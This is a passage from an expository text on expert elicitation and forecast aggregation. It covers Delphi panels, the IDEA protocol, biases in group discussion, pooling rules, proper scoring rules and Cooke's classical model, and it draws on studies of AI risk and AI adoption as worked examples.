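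The argument for having panelists share their reasons is stronger than the experimental evidence for it. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 study in which a Delphi group that received both numbers and reasons was more accurate than one that received only numbers. They also cite a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which both kinds of feedback were better than none.

Their own experiment provides some evidence in the other direction. They had three people classify the messages the students typed, then checked which kinds of message went with accurate groups. Groups were more accurate when members posted more estimates and when they announced a change of mind. Messages that supplied information showed no clear effect. This evidence is weak, because all the categories together explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy and the three raters often disagreed. Students with 90 seconds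 and no internet may also have had little information to share, whereas experts with several weeks and a literature to cite should have more.

An organizer can test why panelists change their estimates by randomly dividing the panel into three groups. The first reconsiders its estimates without seeing anything new, the second sees only the panel's median, and the third sees the median and the reasons panelists gave. Changes in the first group come from reconsideration alone. Any additional change in the second group comes from seeing the median, and any further difference in the third comes from seeing the reasons. The Ipsos study of AI skills could not have used this test because its specialists never gave a second estimate.

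### The Delphi of 272 experts on AI risks

A large Delphi study on AI illustrates these problems. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud, and inequality and unemployment. For each risk they said they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They also judged how vulnerable various groups and sectors were and who was responsible for dealing with the risk.

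The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts received histograms of the ratings and everyone's anonymous comments, with an AI-generated summary above them. They could then change their answers from the previous round, which were already filled in on the survey.

The best-known result is that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes additional measures against them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary, lists it as the first takeaway. The percentages are averages over the panel, and Saeri and colleagues write that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is.

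They applied a consensus rule only to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, which used a five-point scale. At least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to be exactly on it. The paper's methods section gives this share as more than 60%, but a supplement gives it as more than 50%. The difference can matter. Suppose 100 experts rate the vulnerability of hospitals as follows:

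| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 8 | 20 | 55 | 17 |

The median is 4, and 92 experts are within one point of it. Because 55 experts chose exactly 4, the panel reached consensus under the 50% rule but not under the 60% rule. Any threshold is a convention, so readers need to know which one the researchers used.

The panel reached consensus far more often on extreme ratings than on moderate ones. Among the ratings of groups such as AI users and developers, 81% of those with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met the consensus rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Experts may really agree more about the extreme cases. But the scale also ends at 5, so an expert who considers a group very vulnerable and one who considers it almost defenseless may both have to choose 5, whereas experts who differ near the middle of the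 scale have room to choose different ratings.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how much the answers changed between rounds, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement existed at the start. Their data are public, and if they include all three rounds, another researcher could calculate this. The prefilled answers save experts time, but they would complicate the analysis because an unchanged rating may come from an expert who reconsidered it carefully or from one who clicked past it.

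The feedback may also have given some experts more influence than others. The paper reproduces the summary of 12 comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals. The summary opens with the views of the more worried experts and includes one person's prediction that by 2030, AI could do 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on its own. Experts could open the full comments, but many people read only the summary. The person whose prediction appears there is a little like the central member in Becker's networks. An organizer could reduce this risk by varying the order of the arguments in the summary from panelist to panelist.

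Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is a good rate for such a long survey, but dropout can change a result even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the 58 who left had on average put the chance of a risk causing a catastrophe at 5%, and the 214 who stayed had put it at 11%. The average of all first-round answers would be 9.7%, but counting only the people who finished would raise it to 11%, above the 10% mark.

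### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement after feedback is poor evidence of accuracy because the procedure produces agreement whether or not the estimates are accurate. In the panel of five, the variance falls by three quarters whether the true value is 5.7%, 4% or 40%. The size of the drop depends only on w, so the narrow final range reflects how willing the panelists were to move, not how certain the estimate is.

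The standard error, a common measure of the uncertainty of an average, can be too small after panelists see each other's estimates. It is calculated from the spread of the answers and the number of people, and the formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they no longer are after feedback. For the panel of five, the standard error of the first estimates is about 1.6 points, which gives a range of 3.4% to 6.6%. After feedback it is about 0.8 points, and the range of 3.7% to 5.3% no longer contains the true 5.7%. The same caution applies to the intervals in the study by Saeri and colleagues, such as the 16.9% to 26.4% around the average probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities.

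Agreement in the first round is better evidence than agreement in later rounds, because panelists reached it before seeing each other's answers. Even then, they may have relied on the same sources.

A Delphi report should therefore publish the first-round answers next to the final ones, for the same people. It should give the number of panelists who kept their estimates, moved towards the median, or moved away from it, and how far they moved. The Delphi on housework at least reported how many of its experts had changed an answer. The report should also include the first answers of people who dropped out and the exact feedback that panelists saw. Readers can then estimate w and check whether the panelists who kept their estimates had anything in common, such as a profession or a particular argument.

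For the work-hours question, such a report might show that the median went from 18% to 17%, while the middle half of the answers narrowed from 9–30% to 13–22%. Given Becker's results, I expect the final median to be at least as good as the first in most cases, but nothing in the experiments justifies cutting the range by more than half. A planner could use 17% as the central assumption and still run scenarios at 9% and 30%. The planner can narrow that range if the written reasons show that the extreme answers came from misreading the question. For example, if the people who said 30% had been thinking of the share of workers instead of the share of hours, correcting their answers adds real knowledge.

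The Forecasting Research Institute will face a mild version of this problem when it repeats the question to its panel, because the first median, 18%, is now public and some panelists will remember it. If the second set of forecasts clusters more closely around 18%, the experts may have learned from another year of data, or they may have been influenced by the first report. The Institute could ask panelists, after they have answered, whether they remember the earlier median, and compare those who do with those who don't.

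## What group discussion adds and distorts

A panel that exchanges only numbers can miss facts that its members know individually. Suppose four panelists each start from a forecast that AI will assist 15% of US work hours in 2030. All have read that hospitals restrict chatbots, and each subtracts four percentage points for that. Each also knows one fact that the other three don't, and adds three points for it. A software buyer, for example, knows that the next version of a common office program will turn on its AI features by default. All four privately estimate 15 − 4 + 3 = 14%, so the median is 14% and nobody sees a reason to revise. If they told each other what they knew, and the effects were additive, they would arrive at 15 − 4 + 12 = 23%.

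Written reasons can also pass on such facts, but conversation lets people ask what a number means. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had 76 people forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey of one reef would count per two-minute tow behind a boat. During the discussion, one participant told the group that their answer of 60 was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. Another had misplaced the reef on the map and lowered their estimate to 4. From the numbers alone, both errors would have looked like differences of opinion.

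### How conversation bends an estimate

People tend to defer to rank even when rank has nothing to do with the question. In a study published in 1954, the psychologist E. Paul Torrance asked US bomber crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, how much a man makes if he buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. The answer is $20. Crews adopted the right answer more than nine times out of ten when the pilot had it, but only about six times out of ten when the gunner did. On an AI panel, an office manager who has watched staff abandon a chatbot may not mention it after a famous computer scientist has given a forecast.

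On the reef questions, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so deferring to high-status people could do harm. Hemming and colleagues also asked participants to name experts, and the participants named 85 men and 37 women. Participants' ranges were supposed to contain the true value 80% of the time. The typical man's ranges did so 61% of the time and the typical woman's 81%, partly because the women gave somewhat wider ranges.

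Whoever speaks first can also steer a group. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff (2009) had groups of four students solve math problems from a business school admissions test. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one proposed. Students with dominant personalities tended to speak up early, although they were no better at math. The 94% overstates the harm, since the first answer was often correct. But panelists can't check a forecast for 2030 the way students can check a math answer. If someone opens with "at least a third", the group may spend its time choosing between 30% and 35%, even if several members had privately written 10%. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, research suggests that more confident people are no more accurate on average, so a confident tone is no reason to follow the first speaker.

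Groups whose members already lean the same way often lean further after a discussion, which psychologists call polarization. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) assembled small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and the members of each group became more alike. Similarly, a panel of AI company staff might start with an average estimate of 25% of work hours and end at 32%, even if each member responds sensibly to the discussion, because they hear several new arguments for a high number and hardly any for a low one.

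Discussion can fail even to bring out facts that only one member knows, which seems to be the job it suits best. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate the researchers had designed to be the best. When the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate, although each group still had all the facts between them. Groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows, so the four panelists with 14% could easily spend an hour discussing hospitals and still finish at 14%.

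### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a way of running a discussion that limits these distortions. Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with decisions about pests and diseases. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

1. **Investigate.** The experts research the question and write down private estimates. They may consult anyone except each other.
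2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone's estimates under code names, picks out contrasting ones, and asks what could make the true value high or low. The group clears up ambiguous wording and compares evidence, but doesn't try to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second set of estimates mathematically.

As in other Delphis, the first estimates are private, so no early speaker can influence them. The facilitator can also use them to see whom to ask about an unusual number. The second estimates are private too, so people who lost the argument can keep their answers. Code names help reduce deference, though they work better by email than on a call, where people recognize each other's voices. The protocol does less to reduce polarization, which depends mostly on who is in the group, so the guide tells organizers to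 look hard for people of different ages, backgrounds and specialties.

The guide also recommends holding back past data and trends until the discussion, so that panelists don't anchor on them. For the work-hours question, this would have kept the mistaken 2.0% baseline out of the first estimates, but it would also have led to some wild guesses about the present.

For quantities, the protocol uses a question in four parts. A panelist forecasting work hours would answer:

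1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible share of work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible share?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true share will lie within your range?

The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage useless ranges such as 0% to 100%. Confidence starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which people rarely believe.

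Panelists choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to rescale the ranges before anyone can compare them. Suppose a panelist answers 8%, 30% and 15%, with 60% confidence, and the analyst wants 80% ranges. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60:

- lower end: 15 − (15 − 8) × 80/60 ≈ 5.7%
- upper end: 15 + (30 − 15) × 80/60 = 35%

The panelist sees the new range of 5.7% to 35% before the second round and can change it if it looks wrong. Asking everyone for an 80% range would be simpler, but the guide cites an experiment by Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) in which people were less overconfident when they stated their own confidence and the analyst rescaled their ranges.

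### Does the protocol make estimates more accurate?

The reef study is a fairly good test because the researchers could check the forecasts within months. They randomly divided the 76 participants into eight groups, which discussed their first estimates by email for ten days. Fifty-eight people completed the second round, and 13 of the 14 questions produced a result.

Participants typically changed three of their 13 best guesses. Of the 44 people who changed at least one, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' averages improved less. Six of the eight groups became more accurate overall, but when a group's average for a question moved, it moved towards the truth only about half the time. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards.

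The study had no control group that answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Other reports are favorable but give little evidence of what discussion itself contributes. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the protocol did well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by people who helped develop the protocol, credits it with accurate predictions of which research findings other scientists could replicate.

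An example in the guide by Hemming and colleagues is less impressive than it looks. One group's mean estimate for the starfish was 10.16 per tow. After the discussion, three members revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, while the true value was 0.14. But all except one person had started at 0.5 or below, so the group's median was already below 0.5 before the discussion. The revised mean was also still too high to be useful. Australian marine scientists treat 0.22 as the beginning of an outbreak, so a manager who relied on the revised mean would have prepared for an outbreak that wasn't happening.

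### Two groups with the same information

A test of the protocol on AI risk shows how much the result can depend on which experts talk to each other. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware successfully with an AI model's help. The experts made an estimate for each of five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, assuming it was the hardest one the model could solve. They were told to assume a 25% chance of success without AI. Two groups worked separately on the same materials in a two-hour online workshop, with five minutes of discussion per exercise.

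For the fourth exercise, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the estimates were:

| | Before discussion | Mean | After discussion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 52% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 58% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 34% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

Each group became more uniform, and the gap between them grew from 18 points to 25. Group A argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that real attacks are messier than exercises and that few criminals know how to use such a model well. An organizer with only one group would have reported either 58% or 33%, and close agreement within that group would have made the number look reliable.

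This resembles polarization, but five people are too few to establish it. The groups already differed before discussing this exercise, possibly because they had discussed three easier ones. The gap had narrowed slightly on the second and third exercises. Splitting a panel in two is still an easy way to check whether the discussion is producing the answer.

The workshop also exposed a badly specified question. Experts asked whether "can solve" meant that the model could solve the exercise once or every time, and they had been making different assumptions about this. The study that followed, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), defined "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten.

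The researchers also gave the experts far more time. Each expert first studied the whole model of an attack, then privately estimated its parameters and gave written reasons. The researchers collated the answers and led a discussion of the large disagreements, in which experienced forecasters questioned the experts' reasoning. Everyone then received a summary and estimated again. Nobody had to agree with the group or change an answer.

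This thoroughness takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper, reports that nine experts took part. For a single model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, each expert had to make 50 estimates using the four-part question, or 200 numbers per round. The work took weeks or months. A labor planner can borrow the procedure for asking experts, but Murray and colleagues don't claim that their risk-modeling method works for labor market effects.

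### Looking for disagreement

A policy Delphi uses rounds of questions to bring out the range of opinions on a policy and the reasons for them, rather than to estimate a fact. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one in mid-2024 on the future of AI governance in Europe. They invited 203 policymakers, academics, and people from think tanks, other nonprofits and industry, and 29 took part.

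The experts rated how probable and how desirable various developments were, and explained their ratings. The two ratings sometimes differed. For example, the experts considered more citizen participation in AI governance desirable but less likely to happen. If the survey had asked only about probability, some experts might have let their hopes influence their answers without anyone being able to tell.

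Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. Ojanen and colleagues admitted newcomers to get more perspectives, and shared only general findings from the first round. The second round covered specific policies instead of repeating the earlier questions. These choices suit a search for arguments, but the study can't be used to tell whether anyone changed their mind, and its averages would make poor scenario assumptions. It could still help a planner decide which scenarios to write. If experts disagree about whether regulators will enforce the EU's AI law, the planner can write one scenario with strict enforcement and one with lax, then ask an IDEA panel for the share of assisted work hours in each.

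### Four months of argument

Most forecasters were not persuaded by each other in a 2022 tournament designed for that purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. They worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments.

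Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organizers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, so for those they rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how experts and superforecasters failed to converge on good predictions, even though the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were expected to help them do so. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The organizers reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active.

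One explanation is that people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. This could explain why the experts' estimates started high, but not why neither the experts nor the superforecasters moved towards the other group. Some participants put in little effort, but that can't explain why the active ones kept their views. The rewards may also have been too weak on the long-range questions, because a person can predict what others will say without believing it.

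A more convincing explanation is that the two sides disagreed about how to reason without precedent. Someone who starts from how rarely new technologies have caused disasters needs very strong arguments to reach 3%, while someone who starts from what a machine more capable than humans could do may find 3% low. Neither can refute the other with a fact, and the tournament's short-range questions haven't settled the matter, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

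In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. These two groups also remained far apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, with the skeptics at roughly 0.1% and the concerned group at roughly 20%. But when the question covered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, their medians were about 30% and 40%. The discussion therefore showed that much of the disagreement was about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

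### When to pay for a discussion

Discussion is most useful when panelists have misunderstood the question or know different things, and least useful when they know the same facts but weigh them differently. A planner can often tell which by reading the reasons panelists give in a private first round. If one panelist answers 30% because they counted every hour spent in software that has an AI button, a ten-minute conversation could correct the misreading before the planner builds a scenario on it. Discussion will probably not change the views of two panelists who have read the same surveys and disagree about how quickly firms reorganize.

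Discussion can be worth having even when first-round estimates are close, as the example of the four panelists at 14% shows. To decide, the facilitator can ask each panelist to write down one relevant fact they think the others don't know. If none of these facts is new to the others, the panel can skip the discussion.

The time and money a panel needs depend mainly on the number of questions. The guide allows two to six weeks for a panel answering up to 30 questions, plus two weeks to four months of preparation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that the process needs an experienced facilitator and that few people know both AI and the field in question. Estimating a single figure, such as assisted work hours, takes much less time and money. The malware workshop paid each expert $200 for two hours. At that rate, ten experts would cost $2,000,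 which is small next to a national training budget.

Ten people are enough for two separate groups of five. In the reef study, combining all 58 final participants gave no better results than a typical group of five to nine, so a larger panel would mostly add cost. If the two groups give similar estimates, the planner has some evidence that the result doesn't depend on who dominated the conversation. If the estimates differ, for example at 15% and 28%, the planner should run a scenario at each value.

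## Combining many estimates into one

After the last round, an analyst has to combine the panelists' answers into a few numbers for the planner. The choice of rule matters because one common rule turns two forecasts into a range 8 points wide, while another turns the same two into a range 20 points wide.

### Four rules for two experts

Suppose two experts each give a bell curve for the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030. The first curve is centered on 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the second on 30%, with a standard deviation of 8. The analyst can take the mean or the median of the two central estimates, but this discards the experts' stated uncertainty.

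To keep a range, the analyst can average the experts' quantiles. Their 25% quantiles are about 7% and 25%, which average to 16%, and their 75% quantiles are about 13% and 35%, which average to 24%. The analyst can instead average the experts' probabilities. The first expert gives a 99% chance that the share stays below 20%, the second gives 11%, and the average is 55%. Repeating this for every possible share produces the pooled distribution.

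The last column of the table adds an enthusiast who expects 80%, with a standard deviation of 4.

| Rule | Two experts | With the enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of central estimates | 20% | 40% |
| Median of central estimates | 20% | 30% |
| Averaged quantiles, middle half | 16–24% | 36–44% |
| Pooled distribution, middle half | 10–30% | 13–77% |

The enthusiast, like any outlier, moves the mean more than the median. Quantile averaging does badly here because its range of 36–44% is narrower than before, although the experts now disagree more, and even the second expert gives that range only a one-in-six chance. The pooled range becomes so wide that a planner could hardly use it, but it does show that the three experts disagree. One enthusiast on a panel of a hundred would barely change the pooled range.

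*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a simple example of how averaging experts' quantiles can mislead. One expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither of them believes.

Asking experts for ranges can also make their combined central estimate more accurate. In one of the elicitations that Cooke and colleagues analyze, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their central estimates was 533, while the correct number was 200. The median of the distribution pooled from their ranges was close to 200, because pooling gives less influence to high guesses from experts who are very unsure. Over 570 questions, the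 error of the average of the central estimates was typically 1.46 times that of the pooled median.

This comparison is with the mean, so it is only weak evidence against the 18% for 2030, which is a median of central estimates. On two other questions in the same AI survey, using the median expert's estimate or the pooled median made little difference. For the share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles in 2030, the median expert's estimate was 20% and the pooled median was 19.2%. For sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the figures were 25% and 22.8%.

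### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

The law of total variance splits the spread of a pooled distribution into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

For the two experts with means of 10 and 30:

- average variance: (4² + 8²) / 2 = (16 + 64) / 2 = 40
- variance between means: ((10 − 20)² + (30 − 20)²) / 2 = 100
- total: 40 + 100 = 140

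Disagreement accounts for 100 / 140, or about 71%, of the variance. The pool's standard deviation is the square root of 140, about 11.8 points. Quantile averaging would leave out this disagreement and give a standard deviation of 6, the average of 4 and 8, however far apart the two means were.

Murphy and colleagues applied the same law to the work-hours forecasts. Each panelist gave only three quantiles, so the researchers fitted a beta distribution, a smooth curve that stays between 0% and 100%, to each panelist's answers. They then averaged the curves, using the weights that correct for uneven response to the invitations. For 2030, 53% of the variance came from the experts' own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement between them.

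The pool's standard deviation was 22 points, so its variance was 484. The experts' own uncertainty contributed about 257 of that (a standard deviation of 16 points), and disagreement among them contributed about 227 (15 points). If a discussion brought every panelist to the same mean without changing anyone's own uncertainty, the standard deviation would fall only from 22 to 16. A longer discussion will therefore probably not give planners a precise figure for 2030.

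Disagreement among the experts matters less for nearer dates. For the end of 2025, the pool's standard deviation was 5.7 points, and the experts' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variance. By the same calculation, disagreement alone would give a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for 2025, compared with 15 for 2030.

### Which range belongs in the scenario

Of the three ranges for 2030, only the pooled one, 7.3–34.6%, includes both parts of the variance, the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. The 9–30% range leaves out the experts' own uncertainty, and the 9–28% range leaves out their disagreement.

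Suppose a training program costs $10 million for every percentage point of work hours assisted by AI, and the planner wants a three-in-four chance of having enough money. Based on the pooled distribution, the planner needs $346 million. A planner who instead used the upper end of the typical expert's range would ask for $280 million, which is $66 million less, because that range doesn't account for the experts who expect much more AI use than the typical one.

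Using the 30% from the spread of central estimates would be a different mistake, because an expert whose central estimate is 30% sees an even chance of a higher share. The planner can write that half of the experts gave central estimates between 9% and 30%, but not that the experts see a 50% chance of a share in that range. The pooled probability of that range is below 50%, because half of the pooled distribution covers a wider range, from 7.3% to 34.6%.

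The pooled range also leaves out half of the probability, so it is a poor guide to extreme scenarios. A planner who wants a value with only a one-in-ten chance of being too low has to extrapolate from the panelists' answers, and the result depends on the curve the analyst chooses. For a panelist with quartiles of 9%, 18% and 28%, a beta curve fitted to those points puts the 90% quantile at about 40%, while spreading the top quarter of the probability evenly between 28% and 100% puts it at about 71%. An organizer who needs a stress scenario should ask panelists for the 90% or 95% quantile directly.

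### Why a pool of good forecasts can be miscalibrated

Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. An average of calibrated forecasts can still be miscalibrated.

Suppose two analysts forecast whether AI will assist more than 15% of work hours in 2030, and that the chance is 50% before they look at any evidence. One studies worker surveys and the other studies software purchases. Each source points the right way 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. Each analyst therefore says 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. When both say 80%, the average is 80%, but the correct probability is:

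(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%

The average of two analysts' probabilities is too cautious when each has evidence that the other lacks. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) attributes the general result to Ranjan and Gneiting, who showed in 2010 that averages of calibrated probabilities are too close to 50%. The usual remedy, extremizing, moves the average further from the starting probability. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends this method from probabilities to quantities.

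If both analysts had read the same survey, however, the combined estimate should stay at 80%, and extremizing would make it worse. Panelists who forecast AI adoption share many sources, so the right correction for them is between zero and the full 14 points, but nobody knows how large it should be.

For quantities, the same effect makes the pooled range too wide if the individual experts are calibrated. Murphy and colleagues therefore warn that their way of pooling the forecasts may not be the most accurate. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the experts' probabilities at each value instead of the mean, and shows that this is better calibrated when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Under certain conditions, this is the same as taking the median of each quantile, which is the method that produced the 9–28% range. A planner could defend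 that range on these grounds, but would have to believe that the AI panelists are independent and well calibrated.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports that 73% of 322 experts in professional studies failed a standard test of calibration. The experts' ranges were usually too narrow, and pooling offsets this by making the combined range wider.

Tests of quantile averaging have produced conflicting results. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) found that averaging quantiles worked better than averaging probabilities for forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which experts answered questions from their own fields. Averaged quantiles failed the calibration test in 28 studies,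 while an equally weighted pool failed in only two.

The difference probably comes from how much the forecasters disagree. Economists forecasting next year's inflation work from the same monthly data, so their ranges tend to overlap, and averaging quantiles loses little. Experts on AI adoption disagree much more and look more like the experts in Cooke's studies, so the wide pooled range is the safer choice.

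### Proper scoring rules

An analyst who wants to give better forecasters more weight needs a scoring rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

For probabilities, the Forecasting Research Institute uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 70% chance that the share will exceed 15%. The expected penalty for saying 70% is:

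0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Suppose a panelist believes an event is 70% likely, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the panelist would have an incentive to exaggerate.

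For a quantile forecast q with stated probability τ, and an outcome y, the penalty is:

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

With τ = 0.25, this gives the three-to-one penalties that the Institute uses to reward honest 25% quantiles.

Scoring rules also give overconfidence a precise meaning. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines overconfident forecasters as those who score worse than they expect to, and gives the example of an expert who assigns a 1% probability to each of many events, 10% of which happen. Under the Brier score, that expert expects an average penalty of about 0.01 but receives about 0.10.

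Adding up scores question by question can hide a bad forecast. Colson and Cooke (2017) illustrate this with a coin in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads before every toss gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or all 100 times. An analyst has to look at all the answers together to see that 50% was a bad forecast in the second case.

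### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, built a method of weighting experts on this idea in the 1980s. Analysts have used the classical model, as he called it, for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works like this:

1. Besides the questions that matter, the experts answer test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't.
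2. For each question, experts state their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
3. The analyst counts how often the true answers fell into each interval and calculates a calibration score.
4. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher when the expert concentrates probability in a small part of the possible range.
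5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts with a calibration score below a cutoff get no weight.
6. The analyst pools the distributions with those weights.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected proportions by at least as much as this expert did. With M test questions, expected proportions p and observed proportions s, the analyst calculates

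D = 2M × Σ s × ln(s / p)

and looks up the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D. The information score for one question is

Σ p × ln(p / r)

where r is the fraction of the whole range that each interval takes up. The analyst averages it over the questions.

Suppose three experts answer ten test questions in percent. To keep the arithmetic short, the table calculates information from one typical answer.

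| | Answers in each interval | Calibration | Typical quantiles | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | about 50% |
| Expert B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 0.45 | about 50% |
| Expert C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 5, 15, 25 | 1.22 | 0.002 | 0 |

Expert B is less well calibrated than A but gives ranges half as wide, and so gets the same weight. Expert C is the most informative, but six of the ten correct answers fell outside C's 90% ranges. Even without a cutoff, C would get only about 0.2% of the weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores.

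The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the highest score on the test questions. This can exclude most of the panel. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the most widely used version of the method gave the same result as relying on the best expert alone. A planner who convened a panel to avoid depending on one person may not want this, although that person was at least chosen for their performance on the test questions.

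Ten questions are also too few for fine distinctions between experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers, except that one of them got four medians exactly right. The formula counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the median, so the more accurate expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. Hanea and Nane recommend treating any calibration score above roughly 0.05 as good, but in the weighting a score of 0.83 still counts for more than twice as much as 0.39.

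### Does good performance carry over?

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method rewards honesty on every question and whether it works on questions that the analyst didn't use to set the experts' weights.

The scores can reward a dishonest answer. If all ten true answers fall within an expert's 90% ranges, five on each side of the median, the calibration score is 0.55. It would be 0.83 if one answer fell below its range and another above its range. An expert who felt certain about all ten could therefore gain by deliberately giving two wrong ranges. Cooke replies that honesty gives the best expected score over many questions. Few experts would try this on a panel about work hours, so this is the less serious objection.

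Clemen tested the other concern by removing one test question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach on more studies in two analyses, one of which found a significant advantage for performance weights while the other found none.

Colson and Cooke object that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question always lowers the weight of the experts who were right about it. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. If the analyst weights them by how well they predicted the tosses, they get equal weights and together predict 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so their combined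 forecast for the removed toss gives tails only a 32% chance.

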